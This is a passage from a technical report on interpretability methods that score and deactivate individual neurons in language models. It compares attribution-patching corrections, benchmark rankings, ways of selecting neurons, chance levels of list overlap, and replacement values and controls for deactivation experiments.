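Normalisation causes a third kind of error. Before each block, a transformer divides the incoming vector by a measure of its size. Suppose a replacement turns the vector (1, 0) into (0, 1). Its length stays at 1, but a linear estimate starting from (1, 0) includes only the loss of the first component and predicts a length of 0. Treating the divisor as a constant during the backward pass avoids this error. Kramár and colleagues expect this fix to matter most when researchers replace a token's whole vector, since a single neuron contributes only a small part of that vector.

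Zhang and Wang correct the estimate more generally by adding the second-order term, which is half the curvature times the square of the change. For the first neuron in the worked example, this raises the estimate from 0.054 to 0.133, still less than half of 0.295. Splitting the change into five steps and applying the correction to each gives 0.285.

They tested the correction mainly on attention heads. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. On the task of choosing the right name, the error for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.8 per cent to 8.4 per cent with one step and 3.5 per cent with five. For Pythia-410M, one step overshot and raised the error from 22.3 to 47.5 per cent, while five steps reduced it to 18.0. On recall of facts by Gemma-2-9B, the correction reduced the error only from 60.8 to 56.9 per cent.

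For feed-forward neurons, the correction reduced the error by 56 to 67 per cent for values taken before the activation function, but by only 2 to 7 per cent for values taken after it. In this report, a neuron's activation means the value after the function. Zhang and Wang say the gain there is small because the estimate is already nearly linear at that point. The difference between the two results does not fit well with their main claim, that most of the error comes from later layers and little from the activation function, because the later layers are the same in both cases. They do have other evidence for the claim. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

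The correction also needs its own backward pass for each component, so for a single neuron it takes more compute than the exact test. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the estimates that look doubtful according to a reliability score. But the reliability score contains the same second-order term, so computing it for every neuron already takes as much compute as a one-step correction.

Other corrections change the gradient itself. GIM aims to remove a bias that softmax introduces. Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than uncorrected attribution patching on 12 of the 13 tasks they tested, although its developers designed it for scoring connections between components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses RelP, which holds parts of the nonlinear steps constant during the backward pass and can replace integrated gradients. Zhang and Wang, with a co-author,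 also developed Guided-AP, which measures a few effects exactly and uses them to learn how to correct the estimates of the rest.

Researchers can also check whether a ranking has missed important neurons. Kramár and colleagues set aside the top scorers, replace random subsets of the remaining neurons, and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given neuron with that of subsets that don't. At a chosen confidence level, this gives an upper limit on the effect of any neuron left out. The method assumes that the effects of neurons are roughly additive.

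### How the methods rank on a benchmark

Mueller and colleagues tested scoring methods on four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: choosing the right name, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Some methods score neurons, and others score edges, which are connections between components, such as from an attention head to a later feed-forward network. For an edge, attribution patching multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input.

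The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring parts of the model and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a contrasting prompt. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model to all of it, and averages the distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is best. The table shows the mean of this distance over the eleven combinations of task and model.

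| Method | Scores | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, path through the inputs | edges | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching | edges | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, path through each layer's activations | edges | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | neurons | 0.32 |
| Attribution patching | neurons | 0.39 |
| Random | edges | 0.72 |

Following a path improves neuron scores more than edge scores, for which plain attribution patching is already close to the best result. The gap between edges and neurons arises partly because the benchmark counts each neuron as including all its outgoing connections. The benchmark also uses "neuron" for any single number in a hidden vector, so these results are only indirect evidence about feed-forward neurons.

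The ranking of methods depends on the measure. Mueller and colleagues also compute a score that rewards only components that help the model answer correctly (higher is better). On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients scored 1.87 when applied to neurons and 1.05 when applied to edges with a path through the inputs.

The mean distance for attribution patching on edges rose from 0.08 to 0.19 when activations were replaced with their average over the task's data instead of values from a contrasting prompt. This comparison favours contrasting prompts because the benchmark also uses them to test the result.

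Exact measurement did not always give the best result either. Mueller and colleagues replaced edges one at a time and ranked them by their measured effects. On the name task, the resulting distance was 0.02 for GPT-2 Small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, where attribution patching scored 0.15. They used fewer examples for exact measurement because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also note that the effect of replacing one edge may not predict the effect of replacing many at once.

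### The scores side by side

The passes below are for one example or one pair of prompts.

| Score | Question it answers | Reference value | Passes needed | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | What would removing this neuron do, if the slope stayed constant? | Zero | One forward and one backward for all neurons | Underestimates effects where the loss is saturated |
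| Integrated gradients, separate paths | What does removing this neuron alone do? | Zero | *m* forward and *m* backward for each neuron | Costs more than the exact test; doesn't predict joint removal |
| Integrated gradients, one path per layer | What share does this neuron have in the effect of removing the whole layer? | Zero or the contrasting prompt | *m* forward and *m* backward for each layer | Doesn't give the effect of removing one neuron |
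| Attribution patching | What would swapping in the activation from the other prompt do, if the slope stayed constant? | Contrasting prompt | Two forward and one backward for all neurons | Misses neurons that both prompts need; saturated attention; cancelling effects |
| Attribution patching with GradDrop | Does this neuron matter when one layer's influence is blocked? | Contrasting prompt | As above, plus one backward for each layer | Doesn't estimate the size of the total effect; helps little over many prompts |
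| Second-order correction, one step | What would the swap do, if the curvature stayed constant? | Contrasting prompt | One forward and two backward for each neuron | Can overshoot when the change is large; gains only 2 to 7 per cent on neurons |

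## From scores to a set of neurons

A scoring formula gives one number for each neuron at each token of each example. For Llama-2-7b, 1,000 examples of 100 tokens yield about 35 billion numbers. To turn these numbers into a list of neurons, researchers decide which output to differentiate, how to combine the numbers, whether to leave out neurons that score high on every task, and how many neurons to keep. Two teams that use the same formula can therefore get very different lists.

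### Which output, at which tokens

Leng and Xiong differentiate the loss on a task's correct answers. When the answer is a one-word label, the score mostly reflects what helps the model choose that label, but for a summary the loss covers every word, including articles and prepositions that a model could often predict without the news story. Neurons that help with English in general can therefore rank high for summarising.

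In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) differentiate the log-probability of the token the model ranks highest. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so they could score the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. But when the model is wrong, neurons that contribute to the mistake score highly.

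Li and colleagues compared two ways of selecting neurons. One uses the right option's share of the probability among the four options, and the other uses its probability among all tokens, as *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (2024) does. They tested both by amplifying the selected neurons on 300 questions about the types of named entities. Amplifying the neurons selected by probability among all tokens raised the right option's probability by 139 per cent on average, but it also raised the wrong options' by 106 per cent. Amplifying those selected by share among the four options raised the right option's probability by 155 per cent and lowered the wrong options' by 23 per cent. Many of the neurons selected by probability among all tokens apparently just made the model more likely to answer with a letter.

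Researchers also choose the token positions at which to score a neuron. Shilov and colleagues use only the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next one, but a researcher could instead use only special tokens. They acknowledge that in "2+5=", scoring only the last token misses neurons that process the 2 and the 5 at earlier positions. It can still find neurons that matter for addition. Another team had used a different method to link 28 neurons in layer 18 to addition, and 17 of them were among the layer's 40 highest scorers on addition prompts. A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would rarely include even one of the 28.

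### Combining tokens and examples

Suppose a positive score means that a neuron helps performance and a negative score means that it hurts. Neuron X scores 0.3 on half of a task's examples and −0.3 on the other half, while neuron Y scores 0.1 on all of them. Averaging the signed scores gives 0 for X and 0.1 for Y. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.3 for X and 0.1 for Y, so X ranks first even though its estimated effect on the average loss is zero. Leng and Xiong use absolute values but do not say whether they take them before or after averaging.

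*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons that support knowledge of everyday life in different countries. It uses the same signed score as Onami and colleagues, based on the right answer's probability, and takes each neuron's highest score at any token. The maximum suits content that appears at only a few tokens, because an average would dilute it. But the maximum can hide harm at other tokens. A neuron that scores 0.3 at one token and −0.1 at each of five others gets 0.3 overall. Its scores add up to −0.2, which suggests that the model would do better without it.

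They then add up the scores over all examples, weighting each example by the probability $P$ of the right answer, because they expect confident right answers to be more reliable evidence. This weighting is stronger than it looks, because the gradient of a probability already contains the same factor:

$$P \cdot s\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial s} = P^2 \cdot s\,\frac{\partial \log P}{\partial s}$$

If a neuron has the same first-order effect on the log-probability in two examples, one with $P$ = 0.9 and one with $P$ = 0.1, the first example counts 81 times as much as the second. This weighting nearly discards the examples that the model gets wrong, so its bias is the opposite of that in loss-based scores.

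A high pooled score can also come from a minority of examples. Yamamoto and colleagues examined the neuron in Gemma-3-12B with the highest score for culture in general, using only questions where the right answer had a probability above 0.5. The neuron scored above zero on 29 per cent of these questions. It is in an attention block, whose units they also count as neurons.

### Neurons that score high on everything

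Some neurons, like neuron B from the opening example, rank high for almost every task. Leng and Xiong keep these neurons on their lists, while other researchers try to remove them.

Yamamoto and colleagues take each neuron's score on the full prompts and subtract its score on control prompts, which keep the answer options and instructions but leave out the question. A neuron that only helps the model follow the format should score about the same on both, so the difference should be close to zero. They also drop the neurons that score in the top 1 per cent on a reading test where the answer is always a country named in the passage. These neurons may respond to a country's name without contributing any knowledge about the country.

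To be selected for a country, a neuron must score at least half a standard deviation higher for that country than its own mean across 16 countries. This filter is lenient. If a neuron's scores differed between countries only by chance and followed a normal distribution, it would still pass for about five of the 16.

Subtraction can also raise a neuron's rank just because its control score is negative. A neuron that scores 0.2 on the task and −0.3 on the control gets 0.5 after subtraction. It then ranks above a neuron that scores 0.4 on the task and 0 on the control, even though the second neuron contributes twice as much to the task.

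*Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* uses a weight instead. If a neuron makes the list for *n* of *N* queries, its weight is

$$\log \frac{N}{n+1}$$

With 100 queries, a neuron on one list has a weight of 3.9, and a neuron on 99 lists has a weight of 0. Some neurons with fairly high scores still recurred across queries. Case studies linked them to option letters such as "A" and to stop words such as "the". The method classes the neurons that recur most often as common neurons and sets them aside.

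Shilov and colleagues remove 17 "always on" neurons from their list, which are neurons that rank among the top five in their layer on more than 20 per cent of prompts. The model may still need these neurons. When the researchers test whether a small group of neurons is enough to preserve a prediction, they switch off the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers but leave the "always on" neurons running.

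### Where to cut

The share of a model's neurons selected in published work ranges from 10 per cent to a few hundredths of a per cent. Leng and Xiong keep 10 per cent and acknowledge that they used empirical values without analysing them in detail. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the top 1 per cent of feed-forward neurons for every scoring method it tests. Using the same percentage makes the comparison fair, but it does not show that 1 per cent is the right number.

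To justify their cut, Yamamoto and colleagues switched off increasing numbers of top-scoring feed-forward neurons in Gemma-3-12B and measured accuracy on tests of cultural knowledge and of general language understanding. Accuracy on the cultural tests fell sharply until 1 per cent of the neurons were off. After that, it fell slowly and in parallel with accuracy on two of the general tests, so the additional neurons seemed no more relevant to culture than to other tasks. They set the cut at 1 per cent for feed-forward neurons and 0.2 per cent for units in attention blocks. However, they later reported their main results on the same tests, which favours Gemma-3-12B. They applied the same cuts to five other models, which provide a fairer test.

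A single cutoff for the whole model also requires scores from different layers to be comparable. Molchanov and colleagues found that raw scores in image networks were not comparable across layers. Shilov and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the top five neurons in each layer for each prompt, but this selects five neurons even from a layer that contributes little to the prediction.

### NeuronLLM from start to finish

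Li and colleagues call their method NeuronLLM. It has five steps:

1. Take five multiple-choice questions from the task, each with four options, instructions and one solved example. Make three versions of each question with the options in a different order.
2. For each version, score every feed-forward neuron with integrated gradients on the right option's share, using 16 steps. Add up the three scores.
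3. For each question, put the 5,000 highest scorers in a "good" set and the 5,000 lowest scorers in a "bad" set.
4. Drop every neuron that is good for one question and bad for another.
5. For each remaining neuron, add up its scores on the questions where it is in either set. Keep the top 100 as the task's good neurons and the bottom 100 as its bad neurons.

Separating the good neurons from the bad ones allows a stronger test, because deactivating the good ones should harm performance and deactivating the bad ones should improve it.

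The researchers tested the neurons on four tasks: identifying the type of a named entity, dividing a sentence into phrases, judging sentiment, and answering commonsense questions. To degrade performance, they set the activations of good neurons to zero and doubled those of bad ones. To improve it, they did the opposite. Each intervention used 100 neurons in total. They tried eleven mixes of good and bad neurons, from all good to all bad in steps of 10 per cent, and reported the best result.

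Li and colleagues made the 300 questions in each test from 100 originals, chosen so that Llama-2-7b handled half of them correctly. They report changes relative to the original accuracy. The table converts these changes to percentage accuracies, correct to about one point.

| Task | Llama-2-7b: original | Degraded | Enhanced | Baichuan 2-7B: original | Degraded | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
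| Named entities | 60 | 28 | 75 | 70 | 25 | 88 |
| Phrases | 43 | 28 | 46 | 53 | 26 | 61 |
| Sentiment | 56 | 19 | 70 | 54 | 29 | 76 |
| Commonsense | 56 | 28 | 61 | 67 | 29 | 74 |

These are large effects for 0.03 per cent of the feed-forward neurons. Intervening on 100 random neurons, or on the 100 with the highest activations, never changed accuracy in the intended direction by more than 2.4 per cent of its original value. In Llama-2-13b, accuracy after degradation was higher, at 31 to 50 per cent.

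The results of changing good and bad neurons separately also support keeping the sign of the scores. Averaged over the four tasks, silencing only good neurons lowered accuracy by 42 per cent of its original value in Llama-2-7b and 46 per cent in Baichuan 2-7B. Silencing only bad neurons raised it by 11 and 19 per cent, respectively. Doubling good neurons raised it by 14 and 19 per cent, and doubling bad neurons lowered it by 45 and 29 per cent.

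Li and colleagues also argue that good and bad neurons jointly determine performance, because intervening on both worked better than intervening on either kind alone. But the eleven mixes include one with only good neurons and one with only bad neurons, so the best mix can't do worse than the better of those two. For sentiment in Llama-2-7b, the best mix did no better than that in either direction. Choosing the best mix also inflates NeuronLLM's lead over earlier methods, which used only good neurons and so had no mixes to choose from. In Llama-2-7b, NeuronLLM lowered accuracy by 51 per cent on average, and the best earlier method lowered it by 35 per cent. When the earlier method also had bad neurons and a choice of mixes, it lowered accuracy by 40 per cent.

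After the intervention, accuracy is mostly close to 25 per cent, which is what guessing among four options would give. This makes it hard to tell how many neurons matter. When Llama-2-7b answered commonsense questions, intervening on 10 neurons lowered accuracy by 17 per cent of its original value, 50 neurons by 43 per cent, 100 by 50 per cent and 500 by 53 per cent. The decline may level off after 100 neurons because few important ones remain, or because accuracy is already at 28 per cent and has little room to fall further.

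An accuracy near 25 per cent also doesn't show whether the model can no longer judge sentiment or can no longer match an answer to its letter. NeuronLLM doesn't correct for the question format, which all four tasks share. In Baichuan 2-7B, intervening on 100 neurons that appeared on more than one task's list lowered accuracy by 53 per cent on average, almost as much as the 54 per cent for the tasks' own lists. In Llama-2-7b, the figures were 39 and 51 per cent.

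Strikingly, five questions are enough to find neurons that affect 300 other questions, but Li and colleagues do not report repeating the search with five different questions. The rule for dropping ambiguous neurons also depends on the number of questions. If scores were pure noise, the rule would drop 0.4 per cent of Llama-2-7b's neurons with five questions and 58 per cent with 100. Researchers who want to use more examples would have to change the rule.

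### Overlap and its chance level

The overlap between two lists is the number of neurons they share, divided by the number in either. Leng and Xiong use it to explain why training on some tasks improves others. But two random lists also overlap. If each contains a share *p* of the neurons, they have a share *p*² in common and 2*p* − *p*² between them, so the expected overlap is approximately

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

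If two lists each contain a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the neurons, the neurons on both lists make up about 5 per cent of those on either list when *p* is 0.1, and about 33 per cent when *p* is 0.5. Overlap therefore rises with the size of the lists even if the tasks have nothing in common, and reaches 100 per cent when both lists contain every neuron.

To compare groups of tasks, Leng and Xiong combine the neuron lists of three training tasks into one set and those of three test tasks into another, then calculate the overlap between the two sets. Combining lists that differ makes the sets larger, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If each list contains a share *p* of the neurons, three identical lists combine into a set that also contains a share *p*. Three independent random lists combine into a set that contains 1 − (1 − *p*)³, which is 27 per cent when *p* is 0.1 and 87.5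 per cent when *p* is 0.5.

The next table shows Leng and Xiong's overlaps as percentages, with the training tasks named first. The two chance columns are this report's own calculation.

| Share kept for each task | Classification, classification | Generation, generation | Classification, generation | Generation, classification | Chance, identical lists | Chance, independent lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
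| 10% | 20.8 | 21.6 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 5 | 16 |
| 30% | 53.9 | 52.5 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 18 | 49 |
| 50% | 84.5 | 82.0 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 33 | 78 |
| 70% | 96.2 | 94.3 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 54 | 95 |

Between classification tasks, the overlap rises by 64 points as the cut goes from 10 to 50 per cent. Chance alone would produce a rise of 28 points if the lists were identical and 62 points if they were independent. The true rise due to chance probably lies between these, because lists for similar tasks are likely to share more neurons than random lists, but not all of them. We can't calculate it exactly without the sizes of the combined sets, but chance accounts for at least a large part of the 64 points.

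When Leng and Xiong train a larger share of neurons, overlap increases and performance on untrained tasks mostly rises with it. They suggest that the overlap contributes to the improvement. The pattern is weak evidence for this, because training a larger share of neurons automatically increases the overlap and also trains more parameters. They ran a better test by varying the overlap while keeping the number of trained neurons fixed.

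The comparison between columns is more informative than the rise. At every cut, classification training tasks overlap more with classification test tasks than with generation test tasks, and generation training tasks overlap more with generation test tasks. Differences in set size can't explain both results, because the first would require the classification test set to be larger than the generation test set, and the second would require it to be smaller. Tasks of the same type therefore share more neurons, although this may be because their answers have the same form, such as a single label.

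An overlap well above *p*/(2 − *p*) may still not reflect anything specific to the two tasks. Suppose every task's list contains the same 3 per cent of a model's neurons, plus another 7 per cent chosen at random for each task. Two such lists overlap by 21 per cent, four times the chance level for random lists. Shilov and colleagues face a similar problem when they count how often two neurons rank high on the same prompt, because two neurons that each rank high often will often do so together by chance. They compare each count with the number expected from how often each neuron ranks high separately, and keep only pairs that exceed it by at least eight standard deviations. A comparable correction for lists of task neurons would use how often each neuron appears across many tasks' lists, instead of assuming that every neuron is equally likely to appear.

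## Deactivation: does the task need these neurons?

A high score doesn't establish that a task needs a neuron, so researchers test this by switching the top scorers off. Their argument usually runs as follows:

1. Switching off a task's top-scoring neurons lowers performance on that task.
2. Switching off an equal number of random neurons lowers it less.
3. So the task needs the top-scoring neurons in particular.

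Published results mostly support the two premises, but the conclusion also requires two assumptions. One is that performance falls because the model loses what the neurons contributed, rather than because replacing their outputs with zeros disrupts later layers. The other is that random neurons are a fair comparison. High-scoring neurons may differ from them in ways unrelated to the task, such as being more active on any text.

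### Leng and Xiong's experiment

Leng and Xiong first fine-tuned Llama-2-7b and Bloom-7b1 on a mixture of tasks. Their six classification datasets cover sentiment (AmazonFood and SST-2), paraphrase (QQP and Paws) and inference, which means judging how one sentence bears on the truth of another (MNLI and GPTNLI). The six generation datasets cover summarizing (CNN/DailyMail and XSum), answering questions (Sciqa and Tweetqa) and turning data into text (E2E and CommonGen). For each dataset, they measured performance with the top 10 per cent of neurons set to zero, then with an equal number of random neurons set to zero. The table shows average accuracy for classification and average Rouge-L for generation.

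| Model and type of task | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Task's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, classification | 87.7 | 84.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama-2-7b, generation | 45.6 | 42.3 | 32.0 |
| Bloom-7b1, classification | 85.7 | 83.9 | 76.2 |
| Bloom-7b1, generation | 43.5 | 41.1 | 30.3 |

Both premises hold on all twelve datasets in both models. Performance was 5.8 to 17.4 points lower with the task's neurons off than with random neurons off. A lucky draw of random neurons is unlikely to explain such a consistent gap, although Leng and Xiong do not report repeating the draw.

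The neurons clearly contribute to these tasks, but the model can do most of the classification without them. With its SST-2 neurons off, Llama-2-7b labels 84.6 per cent of film reviews correctly, down from 92.4 per cent. Guessing between two labels would give about 50 per cent, so the model keeps about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Across the six classification datasets, accuracy falls by 11.7 points, about a third of what fine-tuning had added. For generation, the loss is about half of the gain from fine-tuning.

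The size of the effect also depends on the model. On Paws, accuracy fell by 21.4 points in Llama-2-7b and by 8.7 in Bloom-7b1, although both started at about 91 per cent.

A random control can't show whether deactivating another group of influential neurons would have done as much damage. To test this in Llama-2-7b, Leng and Xiong's appendix reports switching off each task's neurons in turn and measuring performance on every task of the same type. The results form two six-by-six matrices, one for classification and one for generation, with a row for each set of neurons and a column for each task. In both, the largest effects are on the diagonal, where a task loses its own neurons.

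Comparing results within a column is more useful because it keeps the task fixed and changes only which neurons are deactivated. All six sets are the same size and contain neurons that score high for some task, so the other five are a stricter control than random neurons. Deactivating the task's own neurons still does the most damage. Comparisons within a row are harder to interpret because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. The matrices also don't show how deactivating classification neurons affects generation tasks, or the reverse.

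### The same test on newer models

Llama-2-7b dates from 2023 and Bloom-7b1 from 2022. In June 2026, Onami and colleagues reported the same kind of test on seven newer models with roughly 4 to 20 billion parameters. Three of their seven tasks are multiple-choice questions on Chinese, American and Swiss law. The others are school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine (MedQA), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) and translation (WMT19). They chose neurons using training examples and tested on separate ones. They switched off the top 0.5 per cent of neurons, one-twentieth of the share that Leng and Xiong switched off.

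The table gives their results for three of the models. LexGLUE is the American law task.

| Model | Task | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Task's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | LexGLUE | 70.8 | 71.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 86.4 | 84.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | PIQA | 87.5 | 84.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LexGLUE | 53.4 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 37.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
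| Llama-3.1-8B | PIQA | 83.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | LexGLUE | 20.0 | 46.6 | 15.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GSM8K | 62.1 | 75.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIQA | 11.2 | 38.9 | 23.1 |

In 45 of the 49 combinations of model and task, switching off the task's neurons brought the score below 5 per cent. This effect is much larger than Leng and Xiong's, but loss of knowledge alone can't explain it. PIQA questions have two options, so a model with no knowledge of the physical world could still get about half of them right by chance. Qwen3-14B got 0.8 per cent. The most likely explanation is that it had mostly stopped producing answers that the scoring could recognise. If so, the test shows that the model needs these neurons to answer at all, but it can't show whether they also carry knowledge of physics or law.

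Other results also suggest that the scores depend heavily on the form of the answer. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11.2 per cent on PIQA with all its neurons active, far below chance, and deactivating either random neurons or those that supposedly support the task raised its score. Deactivating random neurons raised the score in 19 of the 49 combinations, but it sometimes did serious harm, as when Gemma-3-12B fell from 39.8 to 7.4 per cent on the Swiss law questions. Onami and colleagues describe performance after random deactivation as almost identical to the baseline, which is roughly true of the two Qwen3 models on most tasks but not of the other models.

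They also varied the number of neurons they switched off. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy dropped sharply between the top 100 and the top 1,000, out of about 1.7 million. In Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, it began to fall between the top 10 and the top 100. When they switched off the top 1 per cent for any one task, performance on all seven tasks fell to nearly zero. They attribute this to switching off neurons that the model needs for everything.

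The 0.5 per cent lists also contain many such neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 5,570 neurons, and 2,055 of them appear on all seven lists. Onami and colleagues removed the shared neurons from the lists and deactivated the rest. This still harmed the task each list came from and left the other tasks largely unaffected. The model could still answer other multiple-choice questions, so a general breakdown is a less likely explanation for the harm.

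Deactivating 0.5 per cent of the neurons did more damage here than deactivating 10 per cent did in Leng and Xiong's models, and it isn't clear why. One possible reason is that Leng and Xiong's unsigned score also selects neurons that seem to hurt performance, so the effects of deactivating both kinds may partly cancel out. Another is that Onami and colleagues also count units in the attention blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the highest-scoring units are concentrated in the queries and keys, so deactivating them changes which earlier tokens the model draws on. The models, prompts and training also differ, and neither study separates these causes.

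### What to put in a neuron's place

Both studies set activations to zero. This can change a model's answers even when the neuron carries no information about the task, because later layers adjusted to its usual output during training. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on every film review, which adds 2 to the logit for "favourable", and the rest of the model subtracts 2 to compensate. The activation is the same for every review, so it carries no information about any of them. But setting it to zero lowers the logit for "favourable" by 2, which changes the verdict on every review that the model had judged favourable by a margin of less than 2. Replacing the activation with its mean, 5, would leave every verdict unchanged.

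Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. Deletion removes information about the current input, and only this effect measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the later layers treat the input as a different one or process it in a way they never processed any training input.

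To reduce spoofing as far as possible, they look for the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, $M(x, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Fixing the component at any constant deletes all the information it carried about the input. So if fixing it at zero does more damage than fixing it at $a^*$, the extra damage must be spoofing. In the film-review example, $a^*$ is 5, and fixing the component there does no damage.

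Li and Janson compared replacement values in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing the right name. For the median component, replacing the activation with the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as replacing it with zero, so almost nine-tenths of the apparent importance measured with zeros came from spoofing. The best constant did 33.0 per cent as much damage as the mean, and 17.7 per cent as much as an activation from another random prompt.

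Those percentages were measured on attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so they may not apply to neurons. If a neuron's mean activation is close to zero, setting its activation to zero has almost the same effect as setting it to the mean, but the small differences can add up across 35,000 neurons. Spoofing is likely to affect top-scoring neurons more than random ones, because top-scoring neurons tend to have large activations, which change more when set to zero. Spoofing may therefore cause part of the gap between the task's neurons and the random ones.

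In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that an abnormal input can disrupt a model's internal steps. On the name task, certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small copy the correct name to the output. On normal prompts, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one name for the other, the heads kept this pattern and attended to the newly correct name. When the researchers instead added random noise to a name's embedding, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). The noise had removed the information and also disrupted the heads that use it. Zhang and Nanda raise the same concern about any intervention that gives layers inputs unlike those in training, including deactivation, and recommend using contrasting prompts where possible.

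*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a method that keeps the components that matter to a task and replaces the others. The method had to keep more components to maintain good performance when it used zeros as the replacement. The paper's explanation is that setting even an irrelevant component to zero can give relevant components in later layers unfamiliar inputs.

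| Replacement value | What it removes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The neuron's variation and its usual level | Later layers lose a constant that they rely on |
| Mean over the task's data | Variation between examples | The mean may be a value that the neuron never takes, such as 2 for a neuron that is always at 0 or 4 |
| Activation from another random prompt | Information about the current prompt | It may conflict with information from the neurons left alone |
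| Activation from a contrasting prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | The model keeps what the prompts share, so the neuron may look less necessary than it is |
| Best constant | Variation between examples | Researchers have to find it by training, and with thousands of neurons the constants may partly make up for the loss |

If setting the neurons to zero and setting them to their mean activations give similar results, spoofing is a less likely explanation. Computing the means takes only one extra pass over the data. Neither Leng and Xiong nor Onami and colleagues report this comparison, so it's unclear how much of the damage in either study comes from the zeros themselves.

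### Why random neurons are a weak control

Deactivating random neurons shows what happens when a model loses any 10 per cent of its neurons. But switching off a neuron that is barely active on the task's data does almost nothing, because its value is already near zero. A random set may contain many such neurons, while a set of top scorers contains few.

Suppose a model has 100 neurons, all with gradients of the same size. Ten have an activation of 2 on any text, and the other 90 have an activation of 0.1. The ten more active neurons are then the top 10 per cent by score for every task. Switching them off removes a total activation of 20. A random set of ten contains, on average, one of the more active neurons and nine of the others, so switching it off removes only 2.9. Switching off the top scorers would probably do far more damage, even though they are no more specific to this task than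 to any other.

In the NeuronLLM experiments, switching off the 100 most active neurons affected accuracy much less than switching off 100 chosen by score, so activation size alone doesn't explain every published result. But neurons with high activations and large gradients on all kinds of text could still rank highest for every task.

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that altering a handful of critical neurons can severely impair a model's language abilities. It measures the damage mainly by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. If the average loss rises from 2 to 6, perplexity rises from about 7 to about 400. The paper uses perplexity because it reacts strongly to local damage and reflects grammar and coherence as well as the choice of the next word.

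A random control will usually miss such neurons. If a model has three of them, a random 10 per cent of its neurons will include none of them 73 per cent of the time, and a random 0.5 per cent will include none 98.5 per cent of the time. A task's list could well contain all three, because every task needs them. Switching off the list would then ruin performance while switching off random neurons did little, so the two premises would hold because of three neurons that aren't specific to the task. Onami and colleagues' results for the Qwen3 models partly fit this pattern. Before they removed the shared neurons, switching off one task's list brought scores on nearly all seven tasks close to zero.

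Leng and Xiong's models kept working, so their lists probably contained no neurons with such drastic effects. Either these models have none, or the linear score missed them. Researchers can check for a general breakdown by measuring perplexity on ordinary text after deactivating the neurons.

### Matched controls

A matched control switches off random neurons that resemble the task neurons. For each task neuron, the researcher randomly picks a neuron that is not on the task list but is in the same layer and has a similar average absolute activation on the task's data. They then switch off the whole substitute set, and repeat the process with several random draws to see how much the result depends on chance.

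Suppose accuracy is 90 per cent with all neurons on, 88 with random neurons off, 80 with matched neurons off and 70 with the task's neurons off. With only the random control, we would attribute 18 points of the drop to the choice of neurons. The matched control shows that 8 of those points come from losing active neurons in particular layers. The other 10 come from selecting neurons by their score, beyond the effects of activity and layer.

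If the researcher matches the substitutes to the task neurons on both activation size and gradient size on the task's data, the two groups will have nearly the same scores, so the comparison no longer tests the score. It is better to measure both sizes on general text. The substitutes are then about as influential in general as the task neurons, so any extra damage from deactivating the task neurons is more likely to reflect their role in the task.

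Matching also becomes harder as the list gets longer. In the example with 100 neurons, all ten active neurons are on the list, so none are left as substitutes. If the list takes the top 10 per cent of neurons, the same could happen in the layers that contain most of them.

In both Leng and Xiong's study and Onami and colleagues' study, the random neurons match the task-sensitive neurons only in number. The closest either study comes to a matched control is deactivating neurons from other tasks' lists, as in the columns of Leng and Xiong's matrices. Those neurons also have high scores, but they may be in different layers or have different activations on the task in question. For Llama-2-7b, this comparison is better evidence than the random control that a task needs its own neurons.

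### Later layers can compensate

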